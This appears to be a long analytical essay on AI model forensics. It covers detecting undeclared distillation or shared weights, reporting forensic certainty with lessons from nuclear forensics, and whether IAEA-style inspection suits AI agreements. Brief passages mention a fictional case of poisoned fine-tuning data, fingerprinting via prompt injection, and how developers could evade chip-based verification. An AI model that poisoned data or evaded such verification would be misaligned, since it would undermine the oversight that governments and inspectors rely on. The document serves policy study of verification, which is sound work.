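People often treat a model's statement about its identity as proof of its origins. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that DeepSeek's V3 had identified itself as ChatGPT in five of eight answers during an informal test. Many readers took this as a sign that DeepSeek had trained V3 on ChatGPT's outputs.

A model cannot look up who made it. It answers questions about its identity as it answers any others, by producing a likely continuation of the text. Since late 2022, people have posted many conversations in which an AI assistant says that it is ChatGPT or that OpenAI made it. A model pretrained on those pages can learn to identify itself the same way, even if its developer never sent a request to OpenAI.

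Developers usually correct this by fine-tuning the model on examples that contain its real name, or by stating the name in hidden instructions at the start of each conversation. If the examples are few, or all in English, the model may still give the wrong name when someone asks in another language. It may also make this mistake when someone runs it without the hidden instructions.

Public datasets are another possible source. In 2023, Stanford researchers published the Alpaca dataset, which contains 52,000 examples written with the help of an OpenAI model. Other public collections contain real conversations with ChatGPT and Claude. A developer who trains on these datasets has used another model's outputs, perhaps in breach of someone's terms, but has not secretly queried that model.

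A developer who deliberately distils ChatGPT has a good reason to remove its name from the data, and can find most mentions with a simple text search. After this cleaning, the developer's model may be less likely to call itself ChatGPT than the model of an honest developer who cleaned its web data badly. Accusers tend to consider only how well copying explains a model calling itself ChatGPT, but they should also ask how often this happens without deliberate copying.

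In *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024), Kun Li and colleagues found that seven of 27 models, or about 26%, misidentified themselves. They compared the models' outputs and concluded that the cause was hallucination, meaning that the models had produced plausible but false text, rather than reuse of another model. This supports the innocent explanation, but comparing outputs cannot rule out a small amount of distillation. The study also did not measure how often web text alone produces the mistake.

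When DeepSeek published a paper on its R1 model in *Nature* in 2025, it said that web pages in its pretraining data contained many answers from OpenAI's models. It denied deliberately adding such text in the last stage of pretraining. This innocent explanation is plausible, but an outsider would need the data to check it.

A model's claim to be Claude may be slightly better evidence than a claim to be ChatGPT, since ChatGPT's name is probably more common in web text. Either claim is stronger evidence if the model also reproduces long private instructions or rare mistakes. The name alone should prompt little more than a closer look.

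### Telling the explanations apart

Investigators could test the claim that a trace was already online by searching copies of the web made before the model's training and counting how often the suspicious text appears. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, regularly publishes such copies, which cover billions of pages. A few examples among trillions of words would be a poor explanation for a strong habit. Finding none would not disprove the claim, because developers also collect pages that Common Crawl misses. No one appears to have published a search of this kind in any of the disputes described above. In the Llama3-V case it was unnecessary, because the bamboo images were private.

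Control models can show how often a trace appears in innocent models. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025), for example, sets its threshold by how often unrelated models agree on its test prompts. The controls should resemble the suspect as closely as possible. Almost any modern model would look guilty if compared with older models that use a different layout and different data.

Bin Adil and Aamir designed their lineage tool to avoid false accusations, which they consider worse than missed copies. Their reference collection includes OpenLLaMA, which has Llama's layout but was trained independently. With each score, the tool reports how similar unrelated models are, and it gives no firm verdict when the estimated probability is between 0.5 and 0.9. In a test on 15 real models, it identified all 13 true parents and made no false matches in 107 other comparisons. The false-match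 rate could still be as high as 2.8%, or higher, because many of the comparisons used the same models.

Researchers could also train control models to test a particular explanation. To study self-identification, they could train four copies of a small model: one on web pages from before ChatGPT's release, one on recent pages, one on recent pages that don't mention AI assistants, and one on recent pages plus ChatGPT's answers. They would then fine-tune all four on the same conversations, none of which gave the model a name, and ask each one who made it. If the second model called itself ChatGPT about as often as the fourth, that response would be almost worthless as evidence of distillation.

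This would take little compute. Training a model with one billion weights on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, or 33 hours on one chip that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at full speed. Results from small models might not hold for large ones, but they would be better than guessing. Nobody appears to have published this experiment, and none of the parties to these disputes seems to have trained new control models.

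Investigators can also ask the developer to produce the alleged source of the suspicious trace. Upstage was able to produce training records. The students behind Llama3-V named a tokenizer file, but it did not match. If a developer blames a public dataset, investigators can obtain an old copy and fine-tune a clean model on it. If the trace appears in that model too, the explanation becomes much more credible.

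An accused developer can run some tests in its own defence. Qiu and colleagues suggest using their method, which lists a model's probable ancestors, to defend against a false claim of infringement. If the accuser's model is not on the list, that counts in the developer's favour, though the method can miss a true ancestor. Records from before the dispute are usually more convincing, because the developer could not have tailored them to the accusation.

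Investigators should ask the developer what its model was trained on before they reveal exactly which phrases made it look suspicious. A developer who has seen the phrases can search the web for a page that contains them and claim to have trained on it.

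## How should forensic findings state how certain they are?

After testing an accused party's explanation, investigators must tell a government or a court how sure they are. Nuclear examiners have tried several ways of doing this, partly because a mistake could lead to war. Unlike most nuclear examiners, AI examiners can calculate some of their error rates exactly, but these numbers are easy to misread.

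### Findings and attributions

A technical finding and an attribution each need their own level of certainty. A laboratory that examines seized uranium makes technical findings. The IAEA's guide on nuclear forensics lists the usual questions as what type of material it is, where it might have originated, and how someone probably produced it. The laboratory may be nearly certain of its finding that the uranium came from reprocessed fuel, even if the evidence for attributing the smugglers' supply to a particular government is weak.

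The consequences depend mostly on the attribution. In a foreword to Debra Decker's *Before the First Bomb Goes Off* (Belfer Center, 2011), Graham Allison proposed penalties ranging from reparations to military retaliation for any state that knowingly let terrorists acquire nuclear weapons or material. *Post detonation nuclear forensics* warns that, however certain the physical evidence is, a nation would face daunting policy questions before acting on it.

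Laboratories are also often less certain of their interpretations than of their measurements. According to the IAEA's guide, confidence in a measurement comes from validated methods, certified reference materials and staff who have demonstrated their competence. But a laboratory might measure the isotopic composition of a plutonium sample to within 1% and still be unable to tell which of two reactor designs produced it.

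### Early reports and final reports

The guide suggests reporting after 24 hours, one week and two months, because some tests take much longer than others. On the first day, examiners can weigh and photograph a sample and take gamma-ray measurements. Scanning electron microscopy fits into the first week, while imaging the finest structures may take up to two months. Investigators' questions also change over time. According to PNNL, scientists may first have to decide whether a material is an immediate health risk, and only later whether it is connected to other seizures.

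A preliminary summary should give the main assumptions and the confidence in each finding. The final report should also list any data that do not fit the conclusion and explain why the examiners discounted them. This makes it harder to hide a conflicting result, such as grains whose appearance does not match the mine suggested by the isotopes.

Early findings may be wrong as well as incomplete. The APS and AAAS working group expected some early information after a nuclear explosion to need revision, and urged governments to plan for "continuing, if narrowing, uncertainty". It recalled the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, where supposedly well-informed agencies made premature and mistaken announcements.

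Political leaders may not be willing to wait. Aftergood (2014), in *Nuclear Attribution and Hot Cognition*, summarises a partly declassified report on a 2009 workshop of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the American intelligence agencies. Participants warned that time pressure could lead analysts to settle on the usual suspects, and distress could lead them to fill gaps in the evidence with emotion. They were confident that the agencies would eventually identify the attackers, but far less confident that this would happen quickly, and they accepted that the agencies might never find a definitive answer in a particular case.

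### Matches, exclusions and grades

Examiners often report whether a sample is consistent with a known group of materials, such as one factory's fuel pellets (an inclusion), or not (an exclusion). If five factories make pellets that would fit, a sample that is "consistent with factory A" is equally consistent with the other four. One reliable difference is enough to exclude a factory, provided that the factory did not change its process and nobody has altered the sample.

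The IAEA's guide notes that shoe and tyre marks are likely to identify a group rather than one person. Most nuclear signatures have the same limitation, but they can still be very useful if other evidence has already narrowed the list of suspects.

Laboratories in the Nuclear Forensics International Technical Working Group's exercises report comparisons using the group's guideline, the Graded Decision Framework. The organisers of the fifth exercise described evidence for an inclusion or an exclusion as conclusive or suggestive. Together with "inconclusive", this makes five grades: conclusive exclusion, suggestive exclusion, inconclusive, suggestive inclusion and conclusive inclusion.

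The two fuel pellets in that exercise had the same average enrichment, so ordinary isotope measurements were inconclusive. Electron microscope images and trace impurities gave suggestive evidence about whether the pellets belonged together, and measurements of single particles gave conclusive evidence. In many other cases, average isotopic composition would be among the best evidence, so laboratories have to grade the strength of evidence separately for each comparison rather than give each instrument a fixed grade.

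The grades are easy to understand, but they don't include error rates. Two laboratories could both call a result conclusive even if one expects to be wrong once in 100 cases and the other once in 10,000.

### Probability and confidence

Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the standards for American intelligence analysis, defines "likely" as a probability of 55% to 80%, "very likely" as 80% to 95% and "almost certain" as 95% to 99%. It has matching terms for probabilities below one half.

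Analysts state their confidence separately from probability, as high, moderate or low. Confidence depends on the quality of their sources and reasoning, not on how probable the event is. For example, someone who has tested a coin can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%. An analyst with one untested informant might judge it very likely that a smuggler visited a certain port, but with low confidence. Under the directive, analysts must not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

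This distinction would be useful in AI model forensics. An examiner may have a model's complete weights and a well-tested method, and still find the evidence evenly balanced. The report should then state high confidence in an inconclusive result.

### Belief and plausibility

Sometimes experts cannot justify any single probability. *Process for estimating likelihood and confidence in post detonation nuclear forensics* (2014) describes a method for such cases developed by Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The method distinguishes random variation from gaps in knowledge, and uses two numbers, belief and plausibility, instead of a single probability. Darby reports in *Applications of evidence theory to issues with nuclear weapons* that Sandia had used this approach for 13 years on safety and security questions for which experts could not assign probability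 distributions.

Suppose three countries, A, B and C, could have produced the plutonium in a bomb. The numbers here are invented. Experts give half the weight of their evidence to A alone. They give 0.3 to "A or B", because some measurements fit both, and leave 0.2 on "A, B or C", because the remaining evidence does not separate the three. The belief in a country is the weight that points to it alone. Its plausibility is all the weight that is compatible with it:

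| Source | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Country A | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Country B | 0 | 0.5 |
| Country C | 0 | 0.2 |

To give single probabilities, the experts would have to divide the 0.3 between A and B without evidence for how to do it. A leader can instead see from the table that no evidence points specifically to B, but that the experts cannot rule it out.

Sandia's method also has to handle verbal descriptions, because many of the factors that matter after an explosion are not numerical. Fuzzy sets let a description apply to some degree, so a bomb design might count as 0.7 "sophisticated". Approximate reasoning then applies rules to these descriptions. An invented example is "if the design is sophisticated and the fuel is very pure, state involvement is likely".

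The weights are still expert judgements, and dividing them into ranges does not make them accurate. Combining the weights of experts who disagree can also give strange results. Lotfi Zadeh, who invented fuzzy sets, described a patient with two doctors. One is 99% sure of meningitis and the other is 99% sure of concussion, but each allows a 1% chance of a brain tumour. The standard rule for combining belief weights discards everything on which the doctors conflict and gives the tumour a weight of 100%.

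### The Bethe Panel

Leaders also need someone to explain why experts disagree. During the Cold War, the Bethe Panel advised the American government on the physical results of foreign nuclear tests and what they implied. The APS and AAAS working group recommended creating a similar panel for nuclear forensics, made up of scientists and current or former senior officials. It would tell decision makers what investigators knew, how confident they were and what they did not know. It would also explain inconsistencies in the evidence and disagreements among agencies about what the evidence meant.

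This last task matters because a joint report can hide a disagreement behind vague wording. If one agency thinks the fuel came from country A and another favours country B, "the source is uncertain" is accurate but not very helpful. A leader needs to know whether the agencies disagree about a measurement, which a laboratory could repeat, or about how much to trust an informant.

But a panel of eminent people may not work well together. Participants in the 2009 intelligence workshop doubted that the best analysts from different agencies would make the best team, and compared such a team to sports all-star teams that play worse than expected.

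Foreign governments may not trust a purely national panel either. The National Interest's *The Evolving Missions of Technical Nuclear Forensics* (2021) warns that other countries might not understand American findings, or might dismiss them as inconclusive. It recommends agreeing before an incident on how to collect and authenticate data, and practising those methods under independent scrutiny. An AI agreement would face the same problem if only one government's examiners could analyse a rival's model.

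### The IAEA's phrases

The IAEA's safeguards reports use recurring phrases, which diplomats read closely. The agency does not appear to have published numerical definitions for them, so the meanings below are inferred from how it used them in the disputes over Iran and Syria.

| Phrase | What it commits the agency to | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Consistent with" | The activity could have left this trace | Other activities might have left it too |
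| "Not inconsistent with" | The agency's data do not contradict the state's account | Whether the account is true |
| "Low probability" | The explanation fits the evidence badly | What the true explanation is |
| "Not technically credible" | The state's account fails on technical grounds | What actually happened |
| "Very likely" | The agency itself asserts that something happened | How much doubt remains |
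| "No longer outstanding" | The agency has stopped pressing the question for now | Whether it ever got a true answer |

The phrases describe different things, so they do not form a single scale. "Consistent with" describes the fit between a trace and an activity, "not technically credible" rejects an explanation, and "no longer outstanding" gives the status of an inquiry. Treating one as another causes problems, as when Iran described a question that was "no longer outstanding" as a closed file.

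"Very likely" is the agency's strongest commitment, because later evidence could prove it wrong. But the agency makes such statements about secret facilities too rarely for anyone to check whether they are right 80% of the time or 99%. An AI inspectorate might examine hundreds of models, so it could give each phrase a numerical probability and later publish how often findings using that phrase turned out to be right.

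### What an exact p-value leaves out

A p-value of 0.01 from Zhu and colleagues' permutation test means that, if two models were independent, there would be a 1% chance of a match at least this close. It does not mean there is a 99% chance that the models are related, an error that lawyers and statisticians call the prosecutor's fallacy. The probability that they are related, given the match, also depends on how common hidden relationships are and how often the test detects them.

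Nor does a relationship between two models establish guilt, since the developer may have had a licence.

Searching a large library makes false matches more likely. If an examiner compares one innocent model with 1,000 published models and accepts any p-value up to 0.01, about ten will match by chance. A simple remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.00001 here. The examiner should therefore report how many models she searched, as well as which one matched.

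### Two hundred models

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an inspectorate examines 200 models, four of which have origins their developers did not declare. Its test detects 95% of undeclared origins and wrongly flags 1% of the other models.

True flags: 4 × 0.95 = 3.8

False flags: 196 × 0.01 = 1.96

Chance that a flag is right: 3.8 / (3.8 + 1.96) = 66%

A test that is wrong about only one honest model in a hundred therefore produces flags that are wrong about one time in three. The result changes greatly with the number of developers who are hiding something:

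| Undeclared origins among 200 models | True flags | False flags | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.99 | 32% |
| 4 | 3.8 | 1.96 | 66% |
| 20 | 19 | 1.8 | 91% |
| 100 | 95 | 1 | 99% |

Nobody knows which row would apply to a real agreement. The inspectorate could estimate this by checking the full training records of some randomly chosen models. Until it does, it should give a range.

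A 66% chance justifies asking for checkpoints but not making a public accusation. The inspectorate could also run a second test on different evidence. If that test has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent, about 3.6 true flags and 0.02 false ones would remain, and a model that failed both tests would almost certainly have an undeclared origin. But if the second test repeats all the first one's false alarms, the chance that a flag is right stays at about 65%.

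Passing the test is much better evidence in this example, because only about one in 970 unflagged models would have an undeclared origin. That figure assumes the test still catches 95% of such models when developers are trying to avoid detection.

### Likelihood ratios

A laboratory can report the strength of its evidence without knowing how common cheating is. It does so with a likelihood ratio:

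LR = (probability of the finding if the accusation is true) / (probability of the finding if the alternative is true)

In the example, the likelihood ratio for a flag is 0.95 / 0.01, or 95. The inspectorate multiplies this by its own odds before the test. With four guilty models and 196 innocent ones, those odds are 1 to 49, so the odds after a flag are 95 to 49, or a 66% probability of guilt, as before. The laboratory is responsible for the 95 and the inspectorate for the 1 to 49, which keeps the forensic finding separate from the attribution.

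The likelihood ratio depends on the alternative hypothesis. If two models share many unusual mistakes, it may be very large when the alternative is that they are unrelated, but close to 1 when the alternative is that developers made both from the same third model, because either history would produce the shared mistakes.

Some evidence that looks damning also has a low likelihood ratio, such as a model's claim to be ChatGPT. In a study by Kun Li and colleagues, about 26% of models misidentified themselves. If 50% of all models distilled from ChatGPT claimed to be ChatGPT, and 26% of other models did too, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.9. The 50% is a guess, and the 26% is probably too high, since not every model that misidentified itself claimed to be ChatGPT. An accuser would need to measure both rates.

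Forensic laboratories often translate the ratio into words. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes gave this example of a scale in 2015:

| Likelihood ratio | Support for one explanation over the other |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 to 10 | Weak |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong |
| 10,000 to 1,000,000 | Very strong |
| Over 1,000,000 | Extremely strong |

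On this scale, a flag in the 200-model example is moderate support. Even an accusation with "strong support" can be unlikely to be true if such cases are rare, but readers may take the phrase to mean that it is probably true. A report should therefore give the number and the alternative explanation along with the verbal rating.

Critics object that a likelihood ratio is meaningless if nobody knows the error rates or has identified the right alternatives. The English Court of Appeal made a similar objection in R v T (2010), a murder case in which an examiner had used likelihood ratios for a shoe print without sufficiently reliable data on how common such shoes were. The objection is serious for AI because the methods are new and developers keep much of what they do secret.

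Forensic statisticians replied that an examiner who avoids the ratio still needs the same information. Anyone who calls a match "significant" is assuming that it would be less common among innocent people's shoes, or innocent developers' models. Writing down the ratio lets others challenge that assumption. The reply is convincing as an account of how to reason, but it does not supply the missing data, and a precise ratio based on guesses could mislead a court more than a vague phrase would.

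A good compromise is to claim no more than testing supports. A laboratory that has tested ten innocent models without a false alarm could still have a false-alarm rate of 26%. If it catches 95% of copies, it can safely claim a likelihood ratio of only about 3.7. With the same detection rate and no false alarms in 300 innocent models, it can claim a ratio of about 95.

The same limit applies to methods with extremely small p-values. If a laboratory produces a false match once in 10,000 cases by loading the wrong file, its likelihood ratio cannot be much above 10,000, even when the p-value is 10<sup>-300</sup>. William Thompson, Franco Taroni and Colin Aitken made this point about DNA evidence in 2003. A laboratory can measure its handling errors on small, cheap models, because the chance of loading the wrong file does not depend much on a model's size.

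### What the AI process models propose

Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose that investigators grade their confidence in each claim by the access they had. In their fictional case of the financial adviser that promotes a fraudulent product, the company that made the underlying model can examine its weights and training data, and concludes with high confidence that someone poisoned the fine-tuning data. The firm that used the model has logs but no weights, so it has medium confidence in its account of how the behaviour reached customers. A regulator can see only outputs, from a model that has since changed, so it reports with low confidence.

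Forensic reports are meant to withstand legal challenge, make sense to non-specialists, communicate uncertainty faithfully and meet regulatory deadlines. Investigators must also consider the possibility that nobody attacked the system and that the model caused the harm while working normally. Even results from techniques that use a model's internals, such as tracing a behaviour to particular training data, should count as indicators and not automatic proof.

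Their grades are closer to intelligence analysts' confidence levels than to probabilities. An examiner with full access may still have only a weak test, as when estimating training compute. In the Llama3-V case, the most persuasive evidence came from the model's outputs. A report should therefore state both what access the examiner had and how strong the evidence is.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge that the field has no agreed evidentiary standards or clear vocabulary for uncertainty when investigators see only a model's behaviour. They have also not tested their workflow on a collection of real investigations.

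The catalogue of traces by Staeves and colleagues could help examiners describe their access more precisely. An examiner could state whether she had the base model, checkpoints, training metrics and earlier audit results, instead of writing "limited access". Staeves and colleagues also note that what a test result means can depend on the test procedure, which is a good reason to publish both.

### A specimen finding

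Suppose a company called Larkfield declares that it trained Heron, a model with nine billion weights, from scratch on nine trillion tokens. Inspectors ask a laboratory whether Heron shares weights with Marlin, an open-weight model of the same size that another company released 14 months earlier. The companies, models and results are invented.

After one day, the laboratory could report only that the models have the same layout and tokenizer, which is inconclusive. Its two-month report might read as follows:

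| Item | Specimen text |
|---|---|
| Hypotheses | A: Heron and Marlin share trained weights, because one descends from the other or both descend from a third model. B: Heron started from its own random weights, though Larkfield may have used similar data and code. |
| Access | The laboratory had both models' final weights. It had no checkpoints or training records for Heron. |
| Evidence | A permutation test gave a p-value below 10<sup>-300</sup>. A second team, using its own software, found a match by comparing activations. The shared tokenizer supports neither hypothesis, because it is public. |
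| Error rate | In blind trials of the whole procedure on small models, the laboratory reported no matches among 3,000 independent pairs and caught 2,850 of 3,000 related pairs. Its false-alarm rate is probably no higher than 0.1%. |
| Conclusion | The evidence gives moderately strong support for A over B, with a likelihood ratio of at least about 950. |
| Data that do not fit | One of the 32 layers does not match. Larkfield may have replaced it, but the laboratory has not confirmed this. |
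| Assumptions | Larkfield submitted the model it declared. At least one of the two training methods treated all hidden units alike. The laboratory makes errors no more often with large models than with small ones. |
| Not determined | The weights do not show which model came first, how much compute Larkfield used, or what its staff knew. |
| What would change the conclusion | Checkpoints showing a genuine run from random weights to Heron would count heavily against A. So would a mislabelled file, or false matches between independent models like these. A licence to use Marlin would not affect the conclusion, but could affect whether Larkfield broke any rules. |

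Inspectors who believed that four in 200 models had undeclared origins would start with odds of 1 to 49. The laboratory's result would raise those odds to about 19 to 1, or a 95% probability that Heron and Marlin share weights.

The inspectors could then estimate the total training compute. Larkfield's declared run took about 4.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. If Marlin's developer reported training on 12 trillion tokens, training Marlin took another 6.5 × 10<sup>23</sup>. If an agreement set a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and counted a parent model's training, it would allow the declared run but not the combined total of 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The inspectors should present that total as conditional, because it assumes that Heron descends from Marlin and that both developers reported their token counts correctly.

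## Is nuclear inspection a fair model for checking AI?

In the invented case of Heron and Marlin, the inspectors had a declaration to check and a file of weights to examine. A real inspectorate would have both only if an agreement gave it the right to demand them. Nuclear laboratories work under such agreements, and much of what they can prove from a swipe depends on them. Several researchers want to build something similar for AI, but critics doubt that the nuclear model fits.

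### The law behind a swipe

A particle of highly enriched uranium is evidence of a violation only if the state had a duty to declare such material and did not. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state must declare all its nuclear material, and inspectors check its accounts through measurements, surveillance and regular visits (Baker, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, 2023).

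Inspectors also need a right to take samples. Where a state has accepted the additional protocol, they can normally take them at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already inspecting the same site. The state may protect commercial or military secrets during the visit, as long as the inspectors can still answer their question. When inspectors first asked to take swipes at Kalaye Electric in 2003, Iran had not accepted the protocol and argued that it was not obliged to allow it. Iran let them take the swipes that August, under political pressure.

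The protocol also restrains the agency. If inspectors find an inconsistency, the agency must give the state a chance to explain it before drawing any conclusion, so a trace alone can only start an inquiry.

The inquiry into North Korea's plutonium stalled because inspectors never got the access they needed. In 1992 the country declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion, but samples from its laboratory indicated that it had done so several times. The International Atomic Energy Agency found North Korea's explanations inadequate, and in February 1993 it asked for a special inspection of two sites where it suspected the country kept the waste. North Korea refused, and a month later announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency's Board found North Korea in non-compliance, but the samples could not show how much plutonium it had made.

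The agency also combines its samples with other evidence. Krawec describes three sources of information: what the state reports, what the agency collects in its own inspections, and everything else, including news reports, scientific papers and tips from other governments. Analysts compare the three and reach a conclusion about each state roughly once a year. A state that wants to hide a plant therefore has to keep its declarations consistent with both the dust inspectors collect and the public record.

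The tips are especially important. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services rather than from its own work. Some of the credit for what swipe samples have revealed belongs to the people who told inspectors where to take them.

### The case for the precedent

Baker's 2023 study compared three kinds of nuclear agreement: those that stop states from acquiring weapons, those that limited American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and those that ban nuclear tests. The strongest verification system of each kind had no known major failures. Weaker systems did worse, including the older safeguards agreements, which focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Still, every weapons programme they missed was discovered or ended before it produced a bomb.

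This record is good but short. Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations under the strongest systems. If a system faced three attempts and caught all three, it could still plausibly miss as many as 63% of such attempts, by the same calculation that applies to a laboratory with three correct results. The count also omits undiscovered violations. Syria's reactor does not count against the strongest system, because Syria had not accepted the additional protocol when it built it.

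Baker considers rules on training AI with large numbers of specialised chips. Inspectors would verify compliance through mechanisms built into the chips. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear negotiators overcame. For example, governments may not want to reveal where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. By a rough estimate, inspections would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, or less.

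The preparation would be substantial, because engineers would have to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing the data on them. Baker also recommends starting with an incomplete system that governments could expand quickly, since every strong nuclear system grew out of a weaker one. Safeguards covered only research reactors at first, and the two superpowers allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

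Krawec argues more modestly that some of the IAEA's individual tools might be useful for AI. She takes no position on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI", and observes that people who reject the idea usually object to the institution as a whole. She judges each of 24 tools by its technical difficulty, the institutions it would need, who would support it and how soon it could be ready.

Of the three tools she discusses at length, she thinks a database of public information would be the easiest to copy. The IAEA's version searches for new material twice a day, labels each item by country and facility, and uses AI to estimate its relevance. Analysts then confirm or discard each item. Independent researchers could build an equivalent for AI without anyone's permission. She rates voluntary reporting by developers as moderately feasible, and it would extend the reports that companies already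 publish about their models. She rates compulsory hardware inventories as the least feasible for now, because no international body has the power to demand them.

All three tools could provide a second source of information to compare with a forensic result. For instance, if a company's weights matched a rival's, a dated archive of model releases could help show which came first.

### What verification plans do with weights

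Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examine how governments could locate AI chips, confirm that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and check that evaluations of a model are authentic. Weights matter mainly for checking evaluations, because inspectors must know that they are evaluating the model the developer trained or uses. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the model in protected hardware that accepts only code both sides have approved. They also recommend strong security to keep weights inside a monitored data centre, so that inspectors can account for every copy in use.

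Baker, Kulp and colleagues give weights a larger role. In their plan, developers confidentially declare their weights, training data and code, and inspectors check that the declared training produced the declared model. Inspectors must also check for undeclared training in both known and hidden data centres.

One proposal for checking AI includes six largely independent methods. One relies on security features inside the chips, and two use outside devices that record either the data passing between chips or physical signs such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These human methods could start soonest, but nobody knows how reliable they would be. Developers could probably evade the technical methods until engineers improve them considerably.

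None of the six involves inferring an undisclosed history from finished weights, but the plan could make forensic tests easier to carry out. It includes small computing clusters, secured by both sides, that could take in a lot of information but release only a little, such as a verdict on compliance. An examiner could in principle use one to compare two rivals' models and release only the result, so neither company would have to show the other its weights.

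Inspectors under the plan would also handle suspicious findings much as the IAEA does. If they found an ambiguous sign of a violation, they could ask for clarification, then conduct a focused investigation, and then demand more intrusive checks. They would consider pausing a computing cluster or imposing partial penalties only after those steps.

Any method that starts from finished weights comes too late to prevent the model from being trained. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, warns that a system that detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning." Chip monitoring can reveal a run while there is still time to stop it, whereas a forensic examiner can help establish afterward what happened and who should answer for it.

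### No plutonium, and no clear line

The best-known objection is that AI needs nothing as scarce as bomb material. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes nuclear controls as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody can get elsewhere. Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to plutonium or enriched uranium, and smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers into China despite export controls. Chinese companies may eventually make equally good chips, and better algorithms may reduce the number a developer needs.

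Supporters of chip monitoring reply that advanced chips are much easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical objects from a very concentrated supply chain. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, attributes this argument to Girish Sastry and colleagues. She notes that they also acknowledge that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that the nuclear field has no equivalent to releasing a trained model's weights.

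Baker, Kulp and colleagues accept that no limit on computing power would work forever. They think verification could be used to monitor the most advanced models long enough to prepare defences before others can build similar models.

Horowitz and Kahn's objection is a stronger argument against trying to prevent the spread of AI than against checking declarations. The IAEA does much of its work in states that are entitled to the nuclear material they have, so inspection doesn't depend on keeping the technology from everyone else. But scarcity does help inspectors look for undeclared work, since a run on a few hundred ordinary chips would be easy to hide.

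Horowitz and Kahn also argue that a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. This difference matters because inspectors need to know how large a violation they must be able to detect. The IAEA plans its checks around the approximate amount of material from which a state might make one bomb, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. No amount of training compute has a comparable meaning. Baker, Kulp and colleagues agree that turning safety goals into measurable limits is an unsolved problem, which they do not try to solve. The critics are right on this point, although an agreement could still set an imperfect limit and revise it.

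### Private companies and fast-changing technology

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and listed the main objections to doing so. One objection, which she attributes to Ian Stewart and others, is that private companies play a large role in AI, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start.

This difference need not prevent inspections. Safeguards agreements bind governments, which must make companies in their territory comply. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention also visit private chemical plants. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, recommends a new organisation for an AI treaty, modelled partly on the one that enforces that convention, especially on its work with industry.

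But they expect competition from the private sector to make inspectors hard to hire and keep. International inspectors earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They also note that chemical inspectors still largely use procedures from 1997, whereas AI changes substantially every six to 24 months. That pace would be a particular problem for a forensic laboratory, because a new way of training models could invalidate the test record that qualified it.

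### Agreement on the danger

Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, makes a political objection. Governments accepted nuclear inspections because they agreed that the threat was real and understood it. In June 2023, he thought nobody had established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world. Other critics Hatz cites add that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to create such agreement.

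Even a shared fear may not be enough for rivals to agree on controls. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body control of dangerous nuclear activities, but the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues argue, Hatz reports, that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading.

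Baker, Kulp and colleagues reply that political conditions can change quickly. The Cuban Missile Crisis led to serious cooperation between bitter rivals, and a near-disaster involving AI might do the same. Their argument supports developing verification methods early, but it doesn't show that governments will agree to use them. Better forensic testing wouldn't solve the problem Daley points out, that a country expecting a lasting advantage from being first would have little reason to accept monitoring at all.

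Governments that sign an agreement may still be reluctant to use it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that states tend not to use their right to demand an inspection when the suspected violator has a powerful ally. They suggest that unusual patterns of computing should trigger an inspection automatically. A forensic finding could also trigger one if the laboratory's false-alarm rate were low enough.

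### The price of being inspected

Inspectors who learn enough to detect cheating may also learn other secrets. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley explains that each side chose its number by weighing how much uncertainty it could tolerate against how much spying it would have to allow, rather than by relying on seismology. They failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have required inspections.

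Daley thinks better technology could make this conflict worse for AI. Better analysis of a data centre's records might expose a forbidden run, but it might also reveal how quickly the country could mobilise its chips in a crisis. The country would then release less data, leaving its rival less certain and more insistent on access. Daley proposes designing each check so that the country under inspection can verify what the check reveals and what inspectors keep, but nobody has shown that this would work against a determined state.

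Developers would be particularly resistant to letting inspectors examine a model's weights, which are among their most valuable secrets. A nuclear plant reveals much less when it lets inspectors take away a few cloths wiped on its surfaces, though those samples can be revealing too.

### Is the comparison worth making?

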